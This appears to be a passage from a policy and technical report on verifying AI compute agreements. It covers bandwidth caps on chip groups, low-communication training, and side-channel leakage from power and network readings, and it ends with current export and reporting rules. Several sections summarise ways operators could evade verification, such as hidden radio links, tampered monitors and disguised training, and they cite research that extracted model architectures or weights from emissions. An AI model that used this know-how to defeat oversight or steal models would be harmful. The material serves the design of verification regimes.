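Hashes are less suitable here because rounding may make a re-run of training differ slightly, and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps store the sampled data itself. The operator would also have to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, since the numbers alone don't show which calculation to repeat.

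Counters, flow records and taps all miss data that takes another path, such as an undeclared cable, a radio link or a disk that someone carries out of the building.

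## Can a verified bandwidth limit rule out large training runs?

A verifier could use byte counts to stop groups of chips from training a model together, although the counts cannot identify a model. The operator would keep fast links within each small group and accept a cap on the traffic entering and leaving it. Each group could still serve users, because text takes up so little data, but it could not exchange gradients as fast as joint training requires. With ordinary training methods, the cap would slow joint training thousands of times or more. With the most bandwidth-efficient method that developers had used on a large model by early 2026, the slowdown could be as small as three to twenty times. The cap would not affect training inside a single group.

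### Fixed sets and slow links

RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp proposed a version of this for new chips in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each chip belongs to a "fixed set" and can exchange data at high speed only with the others in that set. The chips test for changed firmware or added chips and stop working if they find any. In a related design, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of every chip it communicates with, which lets a regulator raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. Repairs are a problem for fixed sets because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and the set has to accept each replacement without accepting extra chips.

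*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the idea to chips already in use by moving the limit into the networking equipment. In its example, 128 H100s are connected to each other by links that run at 400 gigabits a second or more. The group's connection to everything else passes through a device with a physical switch, which allows either full speed or about 1 megabit a second. Inspectors can check the switch in person or with cameras, without seeing any code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

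They chose 128 chips because Meta used groups of that size for most of the training of the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also guess that inference is efficient at about that size. If the operator decided to leave the agreement, it could put the fast equipment back just as easily, so the cap would do little to delay an open violation.

The United States included link speed among its criteria for restricting chip exports in 2022, but dropped it a year later because, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, it had proved too easy to game. A cap on a monitored link is harder to get around because it applies to the data that actually crosses the link, whereas the export rule applied to the speed a chip was designed for.

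### How a monitor could attest to the cap

The device that slows the link could also count the bytes. If the cap is 4.1 megabits a second in each direction, at most 461 megabytes can pass each way in 15 minutes. The device would record the bytes sent in each direction and the position of the switch, then sign the record together with a serial number and a fresh challenge, as a sealed power meter would. The verifier would compare each record with the 461-megabyte limit and investigate any missing records.

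The signature covers only the monitored link, so inspectors still have to count the chips in each group and look for other connections out of it. Scher and Thiergart point out that about 500 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group to join a training run. A hidden radio might therefore bypass the cap, so they suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

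O'Gara and colleagues add that the operator may need to tamper with only a few devices, which could then pass combined gradients from one group of chips to another. Checking a small random sample of the monitors is therefore risky, because it could miss the compromised ones. A data centre with 12,800 chips in groups of 128 would have 100 monitored exits, few enough for inspectors to check them all.

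### The gap between gradients and text

Take the last section's example of a model with 70 billion parameters, whose two-byte gradients come to 140 gigabytes at every step. The time a group needs to send them depends on the link:

| Link speed | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 3 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 19 minutes |
| 4.1 Mb/s | 3.2 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 13 days |

The third speed is what text output would need if each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second and each token took four bytes:

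128 × 1,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 4.1 million bits a second

A training step normally takes seconds. A group of chips that had to wait three days after each step would be useless for joint training, but it could still serve text at full speed.

Scher and Thiergart find a similar gap for Llama 3.1 405B. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds and produced about 810 gigabytes of gradients, so each group had to send about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, they scale up Meta's figure of 5,000 tokens a second on 16 chips. At 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in the model's vocabulary, this comes to 85 kilobytes a second. Sending the gradients takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

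The gap is narrower for pipeline parallelism, where each group of chips passes its layers' results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1-megabit link could carry the results for only 12.5 tokens a second, even for a model designed to keep those results small. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens a second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run. They warn that the gap could shrink, because the results for each token grow more slowly than the model.

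### Training methods that communicate rarely

All of this assumes that the groups exchange full gradients at every step, but they don't have to. In 2019 Sebastian Stich analysed local SGD, in which processors each train their own copy of a model for many steps before averaging the copies. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023) applied this to language models. Each group trains alone for a set number of steps, then sends only the difference between its new weights and the weights it started from. In the first experiments, on a model with 150 million parameters, groups could train for 500 steps between exchanges, and the model performed about as well as with ordinary training.

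Groups can also compress what they send, for instance by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the rest. Scher and Thiergart assumed that developers could exchange data 100 times less often and send 100 times less each time, reducing total traffic by a factor of 10,000. They set their 1-megabit cap to be about 100 times too slow even for this reduced traffic.

Covenant-72B was the largest published run of this type as of May 2026, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, under a scheme that rewarded them for contributing computing power. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each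 one by a factor of 146 relative to four bytes per parameter, or 73 relative to the two-byte gradients used here. Because they exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, the total data sent fell by a factor of about 2,200 (73 × 30).

The groups computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report an upload limit of 110 megabits a second. But an update compressed this much would still be about 2 gigabytes and take well over two minutes to upload at that speed, so the reported figures aren't quite consistent. A verifier should be cautious about using them to estimate how fast a link such training requires.

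The earlier runs that Lidin and colleagues compare were smaller or less successful:

| Run | Parameters | Steps between exchanges | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 100 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1, compressed | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 30 | 67.1% |

MMLU is a broad test with four possible answers per question, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023, scored 65.6% on MMLU, lower than Covenant-72B, but did better on some other tests. The method can therefore produce a useful model of this size. But Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and nobody has published a run at the scale that most compute thresholds target.

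Communicating less also has a cost in quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, from June 2026, tests DiLoCo with eight groups of one chip each. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Steps between exchanges | Chip utilisation at 100 Mb/s | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

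Adding more groups increases the model's prediction error. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) finds that with 128 groups, a small model's error was 16.5% higher than with ordinary training. An improved method reduced the increase to 9.7%. The increase may be smaller for larger models, as Rahman expects, but experiments so far don't establish how well a frontier model would train across 100 or more groups.

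Distributed training methods will probably keep improving, since developers have reasons to want them that are unrelated to avoiding rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that pool their chips over the internet from large companies that link distant data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites, which would avoid the need to find that much power in one place. In April 2026, Google researchers published a further version of DiLoCo in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues).

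### What a 2,000-fold saving does to the cap

A saving of 2,000 reduces the 140 gigabytes to an average of 70 megabytes per step. At 4.1 megabits a second, a group could send this in 137 seconds instead of three days. How much the cap slows training then depends on how long the chips take to compute a step. Meta's steps took about 6 seconds and those of Covenant-72B about 40:

| Saving | Sending time per step | Slowdown with 6-second steps | Slowdown with 40-second steps |
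|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 days | 46,000 times | 6,800 times |
| 2,000-fold | 137 seconds | 23 times | 3.4 times |
| 10,000-fold | 27 seconds | 4.6 times | None |

The table assumes that each group keeps computing while it sends. The 40-second column is probably too favourable to the operator, because the 40-second steps ran on groups of eight chips. A group of 128 would finish the same step much faster. The operator would have to process far more text per step to make each one last 40 seconds, and beyond a certain point this makes training less efficient.

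The table also leaves out incoming data. In the Covenant-72B run, each group downloaded the updates of all the others, so with 20 groups, each received 19 times as much data as it sent. A cap on incoming traffic would slow such a run much more than an equal cap on outgoing traffic, unless a server elsewhere combined the updates first.

Even a modest slowdown can make joint training unattractive, because a single group of chips can train at full speed without sending data to other groups. Joining groups speeds up training only if the number of groups exceeds the slowdown factor. With a 23-fold slowdown, 100 groups totaling 12,800 chips would train about as fast as 560 unrestricted chips, or just over four groups. With a 3.4-fold slowdown, they would train about as fast as 3,800 unrestricted chips. Neither estimate accounts for any loss of quality.

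With a 2,000-fold saving, a cap slows training only if it is below about 93 megabits a second for 6-second steps or 14 for 40-second steps. A cap of 4.1 would slow training in both cases, but the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted would require a cap of 0.9 or 0.14 megabits a second, respectively. Either would also restrict legitimate text output, because 128,000 tokens a second need 2.2 megabits a second even at 17 bits each. Scher and Thiergart think compression could probably reduce a token to less than one bit, which would allow a much tighter cap if it worked in practice.

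Rahman's simulations also suggest that low caps are useful because they make large training runs much more expensive. They model training across many sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. Cutting each site's connection from 100 to 30 megabits a second makes the hardware for a run of 10^25 operations about four times as expensive, and cutting it to 10 megabits makes the hardware about 90 times as expensive. These ratios are uncertain because the model relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups. Rahman doubts that bandwidth caps would work against secret sites, whose operators could buy faster connections. This objection is weaker for a declared data centre, where the verifier can inspect the connection.

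### What the cap costs honest users

Four bytes per token leaves out the extra data that a network adds to each message. Cankaya's estimate, described in the last section, was 250 bytes per token with that data included. At that rate, the same 128 chips would need 256 megabits a second to serve text. With a 2,000-fold saving, a cap that high would not slow joint training at all, since each step's 70 megabytes would take about 2 seconds to send. The proposal therefore works only if the operator bundles many users' tokens before they leave the group and separates them outside. This would require new software and might delay answers slightly.

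The cap would also prevent operators from reading prompts in one group and generating answers in another, because the 1.3 gigabytes of cached state in the last section's example would take 43 minutes to transfer at 4.1 megabits a second. If a user's next message went to a different group, that group would have to read the whole conversation from the start.

Images and video fit within the limit even less well. A 1-megabyte image uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens, so the whole group could send out only one every two seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most groups to text and placing extra oversight on a few that handle other media. Another option is to let all groups receive images but produce only text. Scher and Thiergart accept that blocking image and video generation would be costly.

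Loading a new model would be slowest. At 1 megabit a second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch to full speed occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. A group could also use that time to exchange gradients, but it would have completed about 29,000 six-second steps since the last full-speed period. In the DiLoCo experiment above, quality had already suffered with 1,000 steps between exchanges. The verifier would still have to keep each full-speed period short to prevent many exchanges. It could also leave the outgoing cap in place, since loading a model only requires incoming data.

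### Training inside one group

The cap has no effect on chips that share fast links, so the largest run it permits depends on how much one group of linked chips can compute. The table uses peak speeds that Rahman lists and assumes that training runs at half those speeds. The fourth row is hypothetical and assumes that each of the 576 chips NVIDIA plans to link together is as fast as today's GB200.

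| Group | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 72 GB200s in one rack | 5 months | 4 years | 39 years |
| 256 H100s | 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 576 chips at GB200 speed | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| Google TPU v5p pod, 8,960 chips | 6 days | 8 weeks | 1.5 years |

On chips that can train with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the times would be about half as long. For small groups, the cap is a strong barrier to runs of 10^26 operations, which would take 128 H100s about 50 years. It is a much weaker barrier to runs of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty of 2025, which the same chips could reach in six months. A rule that counted chips would soon be out of date, because a single rack of GB200s already computes faster than 128 H100s. The limit should instead apply to the group's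 total computing speed.

If training across many small clusters becomes practical, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters or making the permitted clusters smaller. It adds that smaller clusters would make chips harder to track and the tracking more intrusive. Smaller clusters would also be worse for inference. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s, and DeepSeek spreads one copy of its model over 18 servers to generate answers.

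The cap also permits any part of model development that consists of inference. Scher and Thiergart note that developers may eventually use most of their computation to generate text for a model to learn from. Groups under a cap could generate that text and send it out as if to users, while a single group did the training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using fixed sets only alongside methods that track or limit total computation over time. A pod of 8,960 chips could reach 10^25 operations in eight weeks without sending any gradients outside, so for a pod that size the verifier would have to rely almost entirely on those other methods.

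## What do the readings give away?

Any reading that shows a verifier what a data centre is doing could also be useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from power and magnetic measurements, and in one case the weights of a very small network. They worked with single chips, mostly ran small models, and usually had much more detailed readings than measuring energy use requires. Readings taken once a second reveal far less about a model's design, but they still show how large a cluster is, how busy it is and how long a training run lasts.

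### What a rival could gain

Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with the theft of models, data and code, and warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise this information. A model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, is also valuable. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *DeepTheft* that a good architecture takes expertise and a lot of computing power to design, and that knowing it can help an attacker steal the weights.

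Operating data can be sensitive too. A competitor that knew how many chips a company was using to train its next model, and when the training ended, could guess the model's size and launch date. The daily rise and fall in power used for inference would help it estimate the number of users. If armed forces used the data centre, a sudden rise in activity could warn an adversary of an operation. Readings from each switchboard could also show a saboteur which equipment matters most.

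When rival states verify each other's chip use, encrypting the readings protects them from outsiders but not from the rival doing the verifying. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, note that hardware for monitoring AI chips could also be used to unreasonably surveil people who use the chips for legitimate purposes.

### Network structure from power readings

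A GPU runs a neural network one step at a time. Different kinds of step draw different amounts of current, which changes the magnetic field around the supply cable. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded this field with a $3 sensor a few millimetres from the cable. The signal dropped sharply between steps, when the chip paused to synchronise. Software trained on 500 other networks identified each step.

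The method recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, correcting the result would have meant changing about 12% of the steps on average. The signal reflected the kind of operation and the size of the input but not the numbers in the calculation, so it revealed a network's architecture but not its weights. When the researchers reconstructed seven image classifiers, they therefore had to train them from scratch. The trained copies performed about as well as the originals.

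Gao and colleagues needed no sensor because they used the energy figures that a server's CPU reports to software. They could read these figures from inside a container, a package of software that shares a machine with others, so another customer of the same cloud company could carry out the attack. It recovered the layer structure of 1,152 unfamiliar networks with 99.75% accuracy, but these networks ran on CPUs, not AI accelerators.

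In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They recorded the power and temperature that an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, reported over two minutes of continuous inference. From these readings, their classifier correctly identified which of four families a model came from 89% of the time on average. Half of the eight published models in the test belonged to one family, so always choosing that family would have scored about 50%. None of the eight had more than about 3 billion parameters.

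Chaudhuri and colleagues also distinguished models by their number of layers and attention heads (parts of a layer that work in parallel), with 96 to 100% accuracy on models they had built themselves. But the classifier chose from a short list of designs it had already seen, so it could not have correctly identified a new, secret architecture.

### Weights and conversations

Stealing weights takes much finer measurements, because the attacker has to detect how the power changes with the numbers the chip multiplies. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for use outside data centres. They held a probe at the exposed surface of the chip and knew the network's inputs. In a part of the study they describe as exploratory, they also recorded emissions from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU,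 while it ran a language model. The emissions carried information about the model's work even a metre away, through glass.

A frontier model has billions of weights or more, so extracting all of them this way looks impractical. But Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief may not need them all. Some companies adapt a freely available model by changing only a small share of its weights, so only that share is secret.

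Other attacks target the text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting prompts and answers from the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, running a 1-billion-parameter language model. *MoEcho* (2025) examines mixture-of-experts models, in which the choice of experts depends on the user's text. Its attacks use traces that the computation leaves in the processor, not meter readings. But if the experts are on different accelerators, the traffic to each accelerator also depends partly on the text. Records that combine thousands of users' tokens would probably hide any one conversation, but very detailed records from a lightly used system might not.

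The result most relevant to large commercial models comes from network traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so the size and timing of the packets depend on the text even when it is encrypted. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used these patterns to identify the topics of conversations with 28 language models. For many of the models, it could find 5 to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, with no false alarms. Several providers have since introduced countermeasures.

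A monitor that logged every packet leaving a data centre could collect the same information, but one that reported only the total every 15 minutes could not. Bundling many users' tokens together, which a tight bandwidth cap would require anyway, would also make the pattern harder to detect.

### From one chip to a rack

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the setup closest to what a verifier might install beside a modern accelerator. They put a current-sensing coil around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They used the recordings only to distinguish training, inference and other computing, not to recover a model's design.

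| Study | Where the readings came from | Readings per second | What they revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Probe at the chip's surface | 20 billion | Weights of a two-layer network |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil around the supply cables | 10 million | Type of work |
| Maia and colleagues | Sensor beside the supply cable | 47,000 | Sequence and size of layers |
| Gao and colleagues | CPU's own energy figures | 1,000 | Sequence and size of layers |
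| Chaudhuri and colleagues | GPU's own power and temperature sensors | 7 | Which of several known models was running |

Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings. It was still using about 39,000 readings a second, not far below the sampling rate Maia and colleagues used to recover whole architectures. A verifier could therefore take readings much less often with this kind of probe and still not protect the operator much.

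A power meter reveals less about a chip's work if it is slower or further from the chip. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, each token took about 7 milliseconds. If the model has 32 layers, each layer takes about 0.2 milliseconds. A sensor that samples 47,000 times a second would take about ten readings per layer, while a once-a-second average would combine more than 4,000 layer computations. Even a fast meter at the rack would miss most of this detail, because capacitors in the servers smooth out such short changes in power.

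A rack meter also adds up the power draw of dozens of chips, which may be working on different requests. Maia and colleagues found that other work on the same GPU reduced their accuracy, and that it masked the signal almost completely once that work used 45 to 50% of the chip. Chips that divide each layer between them may be an exception, because they do the same kind of calculation at the same time and their signals may reinforce each other.

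None of these experiments measured a whole rack. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its methods on simulated readings because real measurements from a data centre were unavailable. The argument that rack-level readings are safe therefore rests more on physics than on failed attacks.

A verifier that re-runs declared work on its own chips also has an advantage over an ordinary spy, because it can make as many training recordings as it likes. Maia and colleagues' method works best when trained on the same model of GPU, and its accuracy fell to 61% on one older card that was missing from the training data.

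### Is coarse telemetry "content-agnostic"?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine readings, each taken once a second, as "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the software that collects them never reads the weights, the training data or the training settings. That is accurate, but someone might still be able to infer some of those things from the readings. Two of the nine are power and temperature, which Chaudhuri and colleagues also used, at seven readings a second.

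A third is the amount of memory in use, which limits the possible size of a model. If a chip never uses more than 20 gigabytes, a 16-bit model running on that chip alone cannot have more than 10 billion parameters. (Software for serving language models often reserves most of the memory in advance, so the limit may be too high to be informative.)

Coarse readings give away much more about how the operator uses its chips. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months. According to the same review, NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 accelerators, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. If the meters on a group of these racks showed a steady 50 megawatts, the group would contain about 15,700 to 18,900 accelerators. The dates when the power rose and fell would show when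 the run began and ended.

A competitor could then easily estimate the size of the training run. If it learned that 10,000 A100s had trained for 100 days, it could assume they ran at half their peak speed and calculate a total of about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. This rough estimate would often be good enough, because most companies run their chips as efficiently as they can. However, Kimpson and colleagues show that a dishonest operator can make such estimates badly wrong.

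Calling the readings "content-agnostic" is therefore fair for weights and data but misleading for schedules, capacity and the scale of training. A compute threshold limits the scale of training, so some part of the verification system has to work it out. The two sides can only decide who sees the figure and how precise it is.

### How much detail does a verifier need?

How much the readings give away depends on the rule being verified. Kimpson and colleagues' limits on hidden computation use only the total energy over the period, so a verifier that relied on them could accept one energy total a month. To recognise training, a verifier needs readings frequent enough to show how power and memory use change. To compare a chip's current with the pattern expected from its declared work, it needs readings close to those that have exposed model architectures.

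Operators could try to protect themselves by disguising the signal. Maia and colleagues obscured theirs by running a GPU stress test in the background, and found that adding unnecessary steps to a network also disrupted the reconstruction but slowed inference. A verifier would have trouble telling these defenses from cheating, since some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguised training also mixed in other work. Switching off the sensors would also protect operators but hinder verification. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, which would leave Rahman and Tajdari's classifier without input data.

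The alternative is to take the readings but restrict what the verifier receives:

| Remedy | What stays hidden | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Training steps, layers and short bursts | Patterns that distinguish training from inference |
| Delayed release | Current activity and plans | Time to stop a violation |
| Analysis on site | Everything except the result | Evidence it can examine for itself |
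| Sealed storage | Everything except the periods it opens | Most of the record |

**Averaging** is the simplest way to limit what the readings give away. A 15-minute total combines 150 six-second training steps, which hides the detail that could expose a model's architecture but still shows when a long run starts and ends. Monthly totals would blur those times too. The two sides could also average over many chips, but the operator could then offset hidden work on one chip by using less energy on another.

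**Delayed release** protects information that loses its value with time, such as launch dates and military activity. It does little to protect an architecture the company will still use a year later. At the rate of hidden work in Kimpson and colleagues' test, 10,000 A100s could perform 10^25 undeclared operations in 90 days, so a 90-day delay would let the operator finish before the verifier saw the first reading. The meter should at least send a hash of each reading immediately, so that the operator can't change the reading without detection while the verifier waits.

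**Analysis on site** would let computers inside the data centre examine detailed readings and release only a pass or a fail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related system in which devices keep receipts for individual pieces of work and combine them into a statement that reveals as little as possible. This works only if a program can decide whether the receipts satisfy the rule. If it can't, an inspector could read them in a controlled room under the operator's supervision and leave with only what they remember. The paper suggests that an AI agent might one day take the inspector's place. A person could check a list of jobs this way, but would need a computer to interpret millions of power readings.

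The verifier also learns very little from a bare "fail". It might be one of the classifier's false alarms, and without the readings the verifier couldn't check or convince anyone else. Yes-or-no answers can still reveal secrets if the verifier chooses the questions. Ten answers are enough to single out one of 1,024 possible designs, so both sides would have to agree on the tests in advance and limit how often they run.

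**Sealed storage** would adapt a method that Cankaya and colleagues propose for network traffic. The operator would store the power readings, and the verifier would hold only their hashes. A secure facility would later analyse periods chosen at random. If 10,000 meters each took 5,000 readings a second, they would fill about 780 terabytes in 90 days, which is modest for a data centre of that size.

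The verifier would need to open very little of the record. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips run for 21.6 million chip-hours. If 1% of those hours contained hidden training, a random sample of 300 hours, or 0.0014% of the record, would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the verifier would still have to recognise the training. With a false-positive rate of 3% per hour, the sample would produce about nine false alarms, against an average of three hours of real training. To find out which alarms were real, the facility would have to re-run some of the declared work, and the operator would have to bring in its model and data. The operator could also claim that a disk had failed whenever the verifier asked for an incriminating hour, so the agreement would have to require backup copies and treat missing readings as a failed check.

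## Has anyone built or required this, and what would it take?

By early December 2026, NVIDIA and the US government had announced several new checks to enforce export controls, covering where AI chips are and who rents them. None measures how much computation the chips do or relies on a sealed meter outside the chip. Operators collect detailed power and traffic readings, but for their own use and with equipment they control.

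### NVIDIA's fleet monitoring

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the product closest to what a verifier would want. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 to help data centres find faults, hot spots and idle chips. A program on each server, called an agent, collects the chips' power draw, temperature and utilisation, and data about their NVLink and network connections. It sends this data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA originally described the tool as opt-in, with customers installing it themselves. The agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

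Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation, though apparently not for power. Every day, or on request, the agent obtains a signed report on each chip's firmware and configuration. A separate NVIDIA service compares the report with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The "measurements" in this report are evidence that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, not readings of its energy use. The power readings pass through software on the operator's server, and NVIDIA mentions no signature on them. An operator could probably alter the agent to report false power readings while the chip still passed its integrity check. The H100 and other chips of its generation can send readings, but Fleet Intelligence's attestation requires NVIDIA's newer Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips.

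On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region already had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed the penalties or how it will enforce the requirement. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, not many more than the 83,000 in a single Meta data centre.

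The software estimates a chip's location partly from network delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a challenge and receives the signed answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away by fibre. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. The operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The weak point, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is the chip's private key, because someone who extracted it could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Hong Kong. The software's "compute zones" are not evidence of location, because users create them and assign machines to them themselves, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

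### Export rules

The US Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one in early December.

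The draft allows inspections of facilities, written assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Even a working location signal would detect a chip's move only after it had happened. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, Foster therefore plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which a chip would not start without a valid licence.

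A second measure, already in force, is a rule on remote access to chips that BIS (2026) released in November. It is aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. They would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations at half their peak speed.

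The rule limits the computing capacity that a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. Suppliers have to keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A power meter would add little to these checks, because 750 H100s draw about 1 megawatt whoever is renting them (1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of other equipment).

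Importing countries may see tracking as a threat. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and referred to American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Export tracking gives the seller's government information but gives the buyer's government nothing comparable. Under a mutual agreement, both sides would accept the same devices and could inspect them. Baker and colleagues also suggest that if a seller's government could verify how foreign customers used their chips, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and chip companies could sell more.

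### Laws on electricity reporting

Malaysia's trade minister said on 12 November 2026 that a new law would make data centres disclose both their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government wants to stop companies from importing restricted chips and re-exporting them. The requirement will cover only GPUs under US export controls, and the government expects to put its data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

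The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's argument that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power alone. Figures from earlier sections support this. A data centre that draws 13 megawatts could contain 10,000 accelerators at 1.3 kilowatts each. The same power could supply racks holding 4,100 to 4,900 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin accelerators, before any allowance for cooling.

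The comparison could still reveal very large discrepancies. At Brookhaven, an idle server with eight H100s drew 1.86 kilowatts. If an operator registered 10,000 H100s in 1,250 such servers, and the building drew less than 2.3 megawatts, some servers would have to be switched off or missing. Smaller losses would be much harder to notice, since removing 125 idle servers, with 1,000 chips, would lower the reading by only about 230 kilowatts. Serial numbers and inspections would reveal more, but the minister did not say whether the law would require either.

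To monitor efficiency, the European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT equipment to report their energy use every year. Data centres used only for defence are exempt. Operators supply the figures themselves, so a verifier could not rely on them.

### How large would a retrofit be?

The number of meters depends mainly on how close they are to the chips. Meta's data centre has 36 accelerators in each rack and about 1,400 behind each main switchboard. Baker and colleagues used four million H100s in their estimate of replacement costs, so the last column applies Meta's layout to four million accelerators:

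| Position of the meters | Meters in Meta's data centre | Meters for four million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 83,000 | 4,000,000 |
| One per rack | 2,300 | 111,000 |
| One per main switchboard | 60 | 2,900 |

Real H100s often sit in racks with fewer chips, which would need more rack meters.

As a rough illustration, suppose that making and installing a sealed meter costs $300 per accelerator, or 1% of the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. Four million meters would then cost $1.2 billion. If a rack meter cost ten times as much, 111,000 of them would cost about $330 million. Even if these prices were ten times too low, both totals would be far below the $120 billion needed to replace the chips.

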